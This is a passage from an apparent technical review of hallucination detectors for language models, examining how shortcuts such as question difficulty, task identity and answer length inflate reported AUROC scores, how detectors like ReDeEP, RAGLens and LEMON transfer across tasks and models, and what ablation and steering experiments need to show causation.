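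A detector may also use question difficulty as a shortcut. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A detector that gives every answer to the hard question the same high hallucination score, and every answer to the easy one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on either question.

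Sharma and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, a test on which a detector that tracks only question difficulty would score 0.5. On TruthfulQA, ACT-ViT fell from 0.854 to 0.785 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.891 to 0.835 for Llama-3.1-8B. HARP, another detector trained on hidden states, fell from 0.78 and 0.80 to 0.68 for both models. Difficulty therefore explains part of these scores, though not most of ACT-ViT's. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. This is further evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

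A probe may also respond to the text more than to the process that produced it. Obeso and colleagues ran other models' responses through the model their probe was attached to. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on that model's own responses. This is useful in practice, but on other models' responses the probe can't be relying on traces of the original error, because the model it reads never made that error.

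These objections also apply to detectors that use attention patterns or interpretable features. Attention scores can track an object's position in a caption, and RAGLens scores can depend on the length of an answer. Readable inputs make some shortcuts easier to notice, such as a detector's reliance on a feature for dates. With a plain probe, researchers have to think of a possible shortcut and then design a test for it.

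## Do mechanism-based detectors win on the same data?

Papers that introduce a detector usually report that it beats its rivals, but the models, labels and rivals differ from paper to paper. A fair comparison would test every detector on the same outputs and labels, and allow each the same number of labelled examples and the same amount of tuning. It would also include simple baselines that use only the type of task, only the length of the answer, or only output confidence. If a detector can't beat these baselines, even a high score gives little support to the theory behind it. Few papers make such a comparison. For example, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz compared SinkProbe only with other attention-based detectors.

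### Scoring well by recognising the task

Dubanowska and colleagues re-examined ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of the supplied documents with its use of stored knowledge. On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, the token version has an AUROC of 0.732 over all three tasks together, but it scores lower on each task separately, with 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for text written from structured data.

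This can happen when hallucination rates differ between tasks. Suppose task A has 80 hallucinated answers and 20 correct ones, while task B has 20 hallucinated and 80 correct. A detector gives every answer in A a higher score than every answer in B, but its scores within each task are random. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a hallucination with a correct answer:

- In 6,400 pairs, the hallucination is from A and the correct answer from B. The detector ranks all of them correctly.
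- In 3,200 pairs, both answers are from the same task. It ranks about 1,600 correctly.
- In 400 pairs, the hallucination is from B and the correct answer from A. It ranks none correctly.

That makes 8,000 of 10,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80, even though the detector is guessing within each task.

RAGTruth has this kind of imbalance. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its texts from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that labels every text from structured data as hallucinated and every other output as correct. Without using the content of the output, the rule scored 0.712 for Llama-2-7B. It scored 0.809 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.818 for ReDeEP, and 0.708 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.753 for ReDeEP.

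They also trained their own probes on the same data. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Structured data | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.395 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.548 | 0.749 |
| SAE probe | 0.711 | 0.618 | 0.639 | 0.711 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.656 | 0.795 |

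The linear probe beats ReDeEP on every task. ReDeEP's score of 0.395 on texts generated from structured data isn't reliably worse than guessing, because each task has only 150 test answers and only 27 of the answers in this one are correct. SAPLMA, a plain probe, also loses most of its advantage when the tasks are separated, so the problem isn't limited to mechanism-based methods.

The AUROC figures for the linear and SAE probes are probably too low. The SAE probe's precision and recall on questions imply that it flagged 41 of 52 hallucinated answers and cleared 62 of 98 correct ones. The average of those two rates is 0.711, which matches the reported AUROC, so the figure seems to come from yes-or-no decisions, which discard most of the ranking that AUROC should measure. However, each probe's figures come from its best layer, which may make them too high.

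The linear probe's advantage is also less consistent on Llama-3-8B. The probe scored 0.875 on questions, far above ReDeEP's 0.597, but slightly below ReDeEP on summaries (0.517) and structured data (0.500).

### Moving the detectors to other datasets

ReDeEP's score can depend heavily on which dataset is used to tune its settings. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on Dolly with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the drop was smaller, from 0.754 with settings tuned on RAGTruth to 0.723 with settings tuned on Dolly, perhaps because recognising the task still helps there.

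They also tested the detectors on SQuAD, where models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-70B labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. After training or tuning on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD, the linear probe 0.514, the SAE probe 0.485 and SAPLMA 0.552. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.686 and an SAE probe 0.668, so the hidden states do contain a usable signal on that dataset.

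Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that all the methods are close to random outside their training data. This conclusion is weaker for the probes because they were scored on yes-or-no predictions. A detector that flags every answer scores 0.5 even if it could rank the answers well, and the SAE probe flagged every answer when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. Some of the near-chance scores may show only that a threshold set on one dataset does not work on another. ReDeEP was scored on how it ranked answers, so its failure on SQuAD is more informative.

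The paper recommends that researchers start with a precise definition of hallucination and then:

- compare a new detector with simple rules based on the training data
- compare it with linear probes
- tune it on one dataset and test it on another
- check that any supposed truth signal obeys logic, for example by reversing when a statement becomes its negation
- try to mark which part of the answer is wrong

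### Labels and answer length

People labelled RAGTruth by hand, but many question-answering experiments use automatic labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common choice, ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Montreal Canadiens", and a model correctly names that team in a sentence of 20 words. Both reference words appear in the answer, but they make up only a tenth of it, so the score is

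$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. Long answers tend to receive this label whether or not they are true, so a detector that responds to length will look accurate.

Human reviewers checked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers, a sample that deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Switching from ROUGE-L's labels to GPT-4o-mini's lowered EigenScore's average AUROC over three datasets from 0.763 to 0.686 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral-7B.

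The score for perplexity, which measures output confidence, also fell on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop; the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. With Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity's average score rose slightly, so bad labels don't consistently favour one kind of detector.

Length remained informative with the better labels. In a test where the prompt included five worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.721 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.713 for Mistral-7B. EigenScore scored 0.747 and 0.694, and its correlation with answer length was above 0.8 for both models. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732. EigenScore therefore has no clear advantage over measuring length, while semantic entropy has a small one. Wrong answers were longer on average, so a detector can reasonably correlate with length, but that correlation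 makes a good score weak evidence for a theory about hidden states.

### Why RAGLens reports larger gains

Xiong and colleagues report results that seem to conflict with the finding that SAE features bring no consistent benefit. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, their SAE detector, RAGLens, scores 0.841 and SAPLMA scores 0.711. Both scores combine the three tasks, and SAPLMA's is no better than the task rule's.

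Combining tasks doesn't explain RAGLens's whole lead, because its scores on the separate tasks are also high: 0.819 for summaries, 0.884 for questions and 0.845 for structured data. These figures probably include answers by several models, since the overall score in a related experiment is 0.881 instead of 0.841. If so, a detector could also gain by recognising which model wrote a summary, because GPT-4 hallucinated in 8% of its RAGTruth summaries and Mistral-7B in 65%.

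The two papers agree better when their results use the same measure. They appear to use the same public autoencoders for Llama-2-7B, and the SAE scores from Dubanowska and colleagues are really balanced accuracies (the average of the two rates described above), which Xiong and colleagues also report. When RAGLens used only the last token of an answer, it scored 0.629 on summaries and 0.691 on questions, close to the 0.618 and 0.711 in the other paper. The gap is larger on structured data, where RAGLens scored 0.745 and the other paper reports 0.639. The full version of RAGLens, which takes each feature's maximum over the answer, scored 0.697 on summaries and 0.772 on questions. Dubanowska and colleagues also tried maximums, but over the prompt and the answer together. If a feature is highly active somewhere in the source document, that maximum could hide its activity in the answer.

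A plain probe also benefits from careful design, which fits the earlier evidence that much of RAGLens's lead comes from how it processes its inputs. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trains a logistic regression on the hidden states of an "observer" model that reads the source, the question and the finished answer. In preliminary tests, averaging the hidden states over the answer's tokens scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher than using the second-last token. Preventing overfitting helped about as much. With ordinary settings, the probe for the largest observer scored 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on test data. A stronger penalty on the weights raised the four observers' test scores from 0.786–0.851 to 0.886–0.900. Poor design can therefore lower a plain probe's score by about as much as the 0.13 gap between SAPLMA and RAGLens.

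### Contextual errors on equal terms

The table lists AUROCs from separate papers for RAGTruth answers generated by the same two models. The plain probe comes from Rathmayr and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-14B as the observer. LUMINA is the method that replaces the documents with random ones.

| Answers written by | Task rule | ReDeEP, chunks | LUMINA | RAGLens | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
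| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.916 |

The plain probe matches or beats every mechanism-based detector here, but the comparison is not fully equal. The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers from six models and uses a newer and larger model to process them. LUMINA needs no labelled examples, and ReDeEP needs only enough to choose its settings. Rathmayr and colleagues claim no improvement over LUMINA because they treat its 0.857 as a score for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on which their probe averages 0.818, but Yeh and colleagues reported the 0.857 for Llama-2-13B.

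The probe's score also depends little on the shortcuts. Across all six models' answers, it scored 0.894 with the tasks combined and averaged 0.859 on the separate tasks, so combining them added only about 0.035. Answer length alone scored 0.712 on questions but about 0.5 on the other two tasks. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the probe's combined score fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

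*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on the same answers from RAGTruth's question-answering task and from HalluRAG. Three open models read the answers, giving six comparisons. RAGLens beat SAPLMA in five of them, with an average lead of 0.024 over all six. LLM-Check, which uses eigenvalues and other internal scores, scored 0.57 to 0.72, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for SAPLMA. Using a single task prevents detectors from scoring well by recognising the task, but they could still benefit from recognising which model wrote an answer, because the models hallucinate at different rates. Token likelihood scored 0.48 to 0.61, but this is a poor test of output confidence because the probabilities come from the model that read the answer rather than the one that wrote it.

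Their own detector, CORTEX, is based on a clearer hypothesis. The open model reads each answer with and without the documents, and CORTEX measures how much each token's hidden state changes. The change should be more coherent for a supported word than for an invented one. CORTEX had the highest AUROC for marking individual tokens in all six comparisons. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, it scored 0.937, compared with 0.908 for RAGLens and 0.882 for SAPLMA. Part of that lead came from a final step that smooths the scores into continuous spans. Without it, CORTEX scored 0.916. On whole answers, it beat RAGLens in only three of the six comparisons. The results suggest that comparing two versions of the input improves on a plain probe, particularly for locating errors, but Furumai and colleagues didn't test a plain probe with the kind of tuning that Rathmayr and colleagues used.

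*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) provides some evidence for using attention features. It trains a classifier on eighteen attention and feed-forward features and reports higher scores than ReDeEP on RAGTruth with all seven models it tested. But the ReDeEP scores it cites, 0.73 to 0.75, are close to what the task rule achieves, so beating them is not a demanding test.

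Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of detectors on the same data, in *OpenHalDet*. They generated one set of answers per model for 17 datasets, had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, and ran 16 detectors on them. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs on RAGTruth and their average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets. MIND, like SAPLMA, is a classifier trained on hidden states. ICR Probe is a trained detector that combines attention maps with changes in the hidden state between layers.

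| Data | Model | SAPLMA | MIND | Perplexity | EigenScore | ICR Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.708 | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.703 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.548 | 0.534 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3-8B | 0.734 | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.579 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3-14B | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.738 | 0.531 | 0.601 |
| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.810 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.620 | 0.607 |
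| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Questions | Qwen3-8B | 0.809 | 0.754 | 0.666 | 0.594 | 0.606 |
| Questions | Qwen3-14B | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.603 |

On RAGTruth, a hidden-state classifier performs best for every model, and output confidence easily beats both EigenScore and ICR Probe. A lack of labels is unlikely to explain ICR Probe's results, since it is also trained on labels. It also did badly in Furumai and colleagues' tests, so either it works only in a narrow range of conditions or other researchers have trouble reproducing it.

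The benchmark doesn't include Lookback Lens, ReDeEP or any SAE detector, and its main results give one RAGTruth score for all tasks. All of the more than 500 scores in the main results are at least 0.5, and many are very close to it. Detectors performing at chance would score below 0.5 about half the time, so Li and colleagues may have chosen the direction of some scores after seeing the results. That would inflate the weakest detectors' scores, but not those of the hidden-state classifiers.

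### Closed-book errors on equal terms

Hidden-state classifiers also score highest on question answering in OpenHalDet, but for the two Llama models, perplexity, a measure of output confidence, trails the hidden-state classifier SAPLMA by only about 0.05. These scores are only a rough guide because they average closed-book datasets such as TriviaQA with datasets that supply a passage. On TriviaQA, output confidence has sometimes beaten plain probes.

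EigenScore does much worse here than in its original tests. The difference may come from the labels, from using five sampled answers instead of ten, or from the multiple-choice datasets, where a wrong answer can be a single letter. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best plain probe beat the best sampling method, EigenScore included, by at least 0.367. The sampling methods were near chance, so far below their usual results that the set-up probably contributed. Attention entropy did well only on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which uses deliberately written false answers.

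Detectors based on more specific theories of recall come closer to matching plain probes but do not outperform them. When Cheang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, attention to the subject was no better than the final token's hidden state at detecting either kind of error. Vicentino's SAE feature for unfamiliar entities was no more accurate than a plain probe.

No study has yet compared classifiers that keep every attention head separate with a well-tuned plain probe on the same closed-book answers. The nearest comparison is van Dijk's on TriviaQA, where attention divergence scored close to a plain probe, but the two scores come from different papers.

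## Do mechanism-based detectors transfer to new tasks and new models?

Training a detector requires labelled hallucinations, which take time and money to collect. If the detector stops working whenever the documents, the task or the model changes, researchers have to label new examples each time. Mechanism-based detectors should transfer better, because a detector that measures a real cause of errors should work wherever that cause operates.

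Mechanism-based detectors should transfer most easily when only the dataset changes, for instance from one newspaper's articles to another's, because the same model is doing the same task and should fail in the same way. Transfer to a new task is a harder test. If models invent details because they neglect the source, a low lookback ratio should accompany inventions in answers as well as in summaries. Transfer to a new model is harder still, because the mechanism has to be common to transformers in general and the detector has to find it in a network with different heads and neurons.

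### New datasets and tasks

The evidence described so far is mixed. Lookback Lens transferred between summarization and question answering better than a plain probe in the original sliding-window tests, but did little better than guessing when Matys and colleagues changed the prompt. ReDeEP and plain probes were both near chance when transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps any text from appearing in both the training and the test data. It reuses the answers and labels that Chuang and colleagues collected from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its detector, CHARM, builds a graph of tokens and links two tokens if any head gives the pair an attention weight above 0.05. A graph neural network then learns what information to pass to each token from the tokens it attends to. The paper proves that such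 a network can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired if it keeps the weak links too, so in principle CHARM can learn anything that Lookback Lens detects.

The table gives AUROCs for single tokens. The plain probe reads layer 24.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Plain probe | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions | questions | 0.719 | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| summaries | summaries | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
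| questions | summaries | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.641 |
| summaries | questions | 0.620 | 0.638 | 0.655 |

No detector scores best in both directions. On average, a change of task lowers the score of Lookback Lens by 0.08, the plain probe by 0.09 and CHARM by 0.10, so attention transfers at most slightly better than hidden states here.

In the original experiment, the probe scored above 0.95 on its own task and below 0.60 on the other. With no shared text, it scores only about 0.72 on its own task. Most of the apparent drop between tasks probably came from an inflated score on its own task, although scoring single tokens instead of eight-token windows may account for some of the difference.

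Plain probes sometimes transfer well. Rathmayr and colleagues trained theirs on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, where the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. Summaries scored lowest even though RAGTruth contains summaries and no dialogue, so training on the same task did not guarantee transfer. HaluEval's errors were written deliberately and may be easier to recognise than natural ones, which could have raised the question-answering scores.

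Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains probes for correctness on each of three datasets, tests them on the other two, and measures how far their accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the margin was 18.9 percentage points on the training dataset and 15.2 on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the probes did worse on new datasets, on average, than always guessing the more common label. It is therefore risky to judge a type of detector from tests on a single model.

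### Hallucination neurons in other domains

Vaddi and Vaddi tested H-Neurons on a wider range of subjects. They took 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For each of five models with three to eight billion parameters, they trained a separate classifier on each domain and tested it on all six. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the models.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
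|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The classifiers average 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. Code lowers both averages because even classifiers trained on code do poorly on it. Without code, the averages are about 0.82 and 0.59, so the drop is just as large.

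Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. They suggest that each domain may have its own stored knowledge, reasoning circuits or pattern of overconfidence. They favour the first two explanations, partly because some classifiers ranked answers backwards in a new domain. For Nemotron-4B, for example, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. They also cite the better transfer between law and science, which they attribute to shared logical reasoning.

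The format of the answers could explain both findings more simply. The code task asks whether a program is vulnerable, and the moral task asks whether an action is wrong. If a model tends to be wrong about code when it answers "yes" and wrong about morals when it answers "no", a classifier that had only learned to recognise "yes" would do well on code and rank the moral answers backwards. The law and science tasks are both multiple choice. The test sets are also small, with between 26 and 264 examples, which makes the extreme scores even less reliable.

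Several of these tasks also have little to do with hallucination. The finance task, for example, is to classify the sentiment of a sentence from financial news, where a wrong label is an error of judgement rather than an invented fact. In Gao and colleagues' tests, H-Neurons transferred better to question answering, which is closer to the original task.

The experiment shows that an H-Neuron classifier trained on trivia is not a general error detector. It doesn't show that neurons transfer worse than other signals, because Vaddi and Vaddi did not test a plain probe or output confidence on the same answers. A different choice of neurons in each domain would not prove that the mechanisms differ either, because the signal is spread across many neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, random groups of a few hundred neurons detected medical errors about as well as carefully selected ones.

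### Between contextual and closed-book hallucination

Detectors may transfer poorly between the two kinds of hallucination. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares five pairs of models matched for size and training data, each made up of a transformer and a Mamba model, which has no attention. The Mamba models failed to recall facts just as often as the transformers, but they were less likely to adopt a misleading statement from the prompt. This suggests that attention affects how a model uses its context much more than whether it knows a fact, although adopting a misleading statement is not a contextual hallucination.

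Detectors transfer partially. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a detector that combines several signals for each token. When trained on PsiloQA, a set of closed-book answers, the detector scored 0.744 on the contextual hallucinations in RAGTruth, compared with 0.840 when trained on RAGTruth itself. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, it scored 0.634.

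The paper attributes the asymmetry to the share of hallucinated tokens in the training data, which is 53% in PsiloQA and 5.6% in RAGTruth. Another possibility is that a detector trained on RAGTruth learns to rely on signs of how the model uses a document, which mean little when no document is present.

*RAGognizer* (2026) builds a hallucination detector into a language model by fine-tuning the two together on answers based on supplied documents. All the detectors it tested did much worse when the documents were removed, though RAGognizer still came second with a score of 69.26%. The paper concludes that hallucinations with and without supplied documents have overlapping but not identical signals.

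### Reading another model's text or its internals

"Cross-model transfer" can mean keeping a detector attached to one model and running that model on text generated by other models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that hidden-state detectors work in this setting even when the text comes from a different model family. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But for answers from any given model, the best detector was typically the one attached to the largest model, Qwen3 32B, so the size of the detector's model seems to matter more than whether that model generated the answers.

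This is useful, but it provides little evidence about shared mechanisms, because the detector's inputs always come from the same network. A stricter test is to apply a classifier trained on one model's internals to another model's. Plain probes usually fail that test. *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of probe between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose hidden states all have the same length. Every probe worked well on the model it was trained on and performed close to chance on the others. This is expected, because there is no reason for the 500th entry of a hidden state to mean the same thing in two separately trained models.

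Attention head 5 in one model may not do the same job as head 5 in another, and the two models may have different numbers of heads. Chuang and colleagues addressed this for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads, and Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600. They ran the same text through both models, then fitted a linear regression that predicts each of the 7B model's lookback ratios from all of the 13B model's. A classifier trained on the 7B model can take the predicted ratios as input without retraining.

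The next table gives AUROCs on the 13B model for marked spans.

| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier from 13B | Classifier from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions | summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 |
| summaries | questions | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| questions | questions | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The transferred classifier keeps much of its accuracy but loses 0.06 to 0.13. The loss is at most 0.02 on sliding windows, but even the classifier trained on the 13B model scores only 0.60 to 0.64 there. Using the transferred classifier to guide the 13B model's writing raised the share of XSum summaries without hallucinations by 3.2 percentage points, but brought no significant improvement when the task also changed.

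The two models come from the same family, so this is an easy case of transfer. Chuang and colleagues also did not fit a similar map between the models' hidden states. A plain probe might have transferred just as well with such a map.

### LEMON: ignoring the order of the heads

Bar-Shalom and colleagues first found that heads match poorly across model families. They had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B describe a restaurant that closes on Mondays, and both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the head-by-head correlation between their lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" was only 0.04. Over 104 hallucinated words that both models produced, the average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19.

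The LEMON detector does not need a translation. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with the parts of the output matrix that process their results, does not change what the layer computes. A head's number is therefore arbitrary, and a detector meant for many models should give the same score whatever the order of the heads.

Suppose that two heads in one model have lookback ratios of 0.9 and 0.2, and that another model has the same two heads in reverse order. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1 gives 0.7 for the first model and −0.7 for the second. The average of the squared ratios is 0.425 for both. LEMON learns a much richer function of this kind. In its more accurate version, it applies the same network $f$ to the attention of every head, averages the results over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads, and passes the average to a second network $g$:

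$$\text{score} = g\Bigl(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\text{attention of head } h \text{ in layer } \ell)\Bigr)$$

The average also makes the score independent of the order of the layers. This is an assumption, since reordering the layers would change what the model computes. It makes some sense when comparing models, because layer 24 is close to the end of a 28-layer model but little more than halfway through a 40-layer one.

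LEMON simplifies CHARM's network of tokens by merging the prompt into a single node and grouping the answer into windows of eight tokens. It also receives the probability the model gave each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each model was held out once. They scored RAGTruth's three tasks separately, so a detector could not raise its AUROC by recognising the task. The table gives the average AUROC over the three tasks.

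| Unseen model | LEMON | Output probability | Lookback, heads matched | Lookback | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.749 | 0.578 | 0.613 | 0.488 | 0.529 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.755 | 0.523 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.525 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.575 | 0.495 | 0.510 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.524 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.662 | 0.616 | 0.501 | 0.543 | 0.493 |
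| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.663 | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.694 | 0.598 | 0.571 | 0.515 | 0.514 |

LEMON scores highest for every model. The lower scores for the last three may be partly due to noisier labels. People labelled the answers of the first three models, but Qwen2.5-32B labelled the rest, and an audit found that Qwen often flagged statements the source supported.

The hidden-state probe had no realistic chance in this test because Bar-Shalom and colleagues padded the hidden states to a common length and compressed them, but did not align their directions across models. The comparison shows that an unaligned probe fails, as in *CHORD*, but does not show how well an aligned one would do.

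LEMON adds little to generation time. On Llama-2-13B, the more accurate version added 6% to the time to generate each token and the other version added 8%. Most of the added time is spent extracting the attention weights and updating the network of tokens. LEMON can also stop an answer as soon as it detects a possible hallucination. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B's answers to questions, using a threshold that let users see 90% of the text on average. The rate of hallucination fell by more than 43%, and 73% of the answers still finished.

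### Shared mechanism or better architecture

LEMON's success depends heavily on its architecture. CHARM, trained on the same attention data, averaged 0.481 on unseen models, no better than guessing. A version of LEMON with access to the same signals, but which depends on the order of the attention heads, scored 0.587. Choosing attention as the input based on a theory about how errors arise was therefore not enough for transfer.

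Without token probabilities, LEMON still scored 0.656 on unseen models, so some pattern in the attention weights must recur across models. A network trained on token probabilities alone did almost as well, scoring 0.645, compared with 0.598 for the untrained probability score. Almost half of LEMON's lead over output probability therefore comes from learning to use the probabilities better. The small advantage of attention over probabilities comes almost entirely from Llama-2-7B, a larger version of which was among the training models. Over the other five models, attention averages 0.647 and probabilities average 0.644.

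*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) confirms that a detector can transfer between models without using any internals. Its detector, GURI, uses only output probabilities and the tokens they belong to. Trained on one model's answers and tested on another's, GURI beat the second model's own confidence score in 17 of 18 tests. Probabilities are on the same scale in every model, so they don't have to be translated. When the dataset changed along with the model, GURI no longer beat the confidence score on average.

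LEMON did better when both the task and the model changed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the detectors trained on RAGTruth to closed-book answers from ten other models. The average AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for output probability. Results ranged from 0.551 for Phi-4-mini, where output probability did better, to 0.794 for SmolLM2-1.7B, and each model contributed only 53 to 100 answers. LEMON lost little accuracy in moving to these questions, although they come with no document. It therefore cannot have been detecting neglect of a document there, which makes it harder to explain what it has learned.

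LEMON therefore probably does not transfer the mechanism that first motivated the lookback ratio. It may instead transfer a more general sign of uncertainty that appears in both attention and probabilities. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not run the closed-book test with attention alone, so the probabilities may account for most of the result. Position is another possible explanation, as it was for image captions. A baseline that uses only each window's position would test this, but the paper does not include one.

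The advantage also shrinks once there are labels for the new model. With ten labelled examples, a classifier trained on LEMON's internal features beat one trained on ordinary lookback ratios by 0.022. With more examples, the two did about equally well.

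## Do the features that detect hallucination cause it?

A detector that transfers to new tasks may still rely on a by-product of errors, as LEMON may do if it detects a general sign of uncertainty. Accuracy does not show whether a feature causes hallucination, because a by-product can separate right answers from wrong ones just as well. To find out whether a feature contributes to hallucination, researchers have to change it inside the model and see what happens to the answers.

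### What a causal claim requires

Almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes, so a change in its answers doesn't show that the disturbed features cause hallucination. For comparison, researchers also need to disturb the same number of randomly chosen neurons or heads, or add a random direction of the same length. In the replication of the H-Neuron experiments, switching off random neurons accounted for more than half of the lost accuracy. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* uses a fairly strict version of this comparison, testing a steering direction against 100 random directions of the same length and ten directions built from pairs of irrelevant words.

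The change also has to make the answers truer. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and an intervention makes it decline 20 of the questions it got wrong and 15 of those it got right. The number of false answers falls by half, but none has been corrected, and the model is less useful. Steering with entity features worked mainly by causing such refusals. If most of the statements in a true-or-false test are false, an intervention can also raise accuracy just by making the model answer "false" more often.

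An intervention can lower the hallucination rate in image captions by making them shorter. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that VTI, a steering method meant to reduce invented objects, also makes models end their captions early. Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a shorter caption contains fewer of them even if the model uses the image no better.

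Finally, the model has to keep its general abilities. An intervention that turns the output into gibberish also removes the invented facts.

### Ablation, steering and redundancy

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a feature at its ordinary strength. To ablate a direction $d$ of length 1, researchers subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

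If the model's state $h$ is (3, 4) and the feature's direction $d$ is (1, 0), removing $d$ from $h$ leaves (0, 4). If removing $d$ changes the answers more than removing a random direction does, the model was probably using the feature.

Steering tests whether pushing a hidden state along a direction can change the output, but the push may be far stronger than anything the model produces by itself. Che and Li found this problem with the entity features, which had little effect at normal strength. A third method, patching, copies a hidden state or one component's output from one run of the model into another. The copied values are realistic, but they may not fit the rest of the new run.

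Redundancy can hide a cause from all these methods. Suppose a model gives a false answer whenever either of two neurons is active, and both are active. Switching off one neuron changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither causes the false answer. Redundancy also weakens the random control. If hundreds of neurons carry the same signal, a random set will contain some of them, and the difference in effect between chosen and random neurons will shrink.

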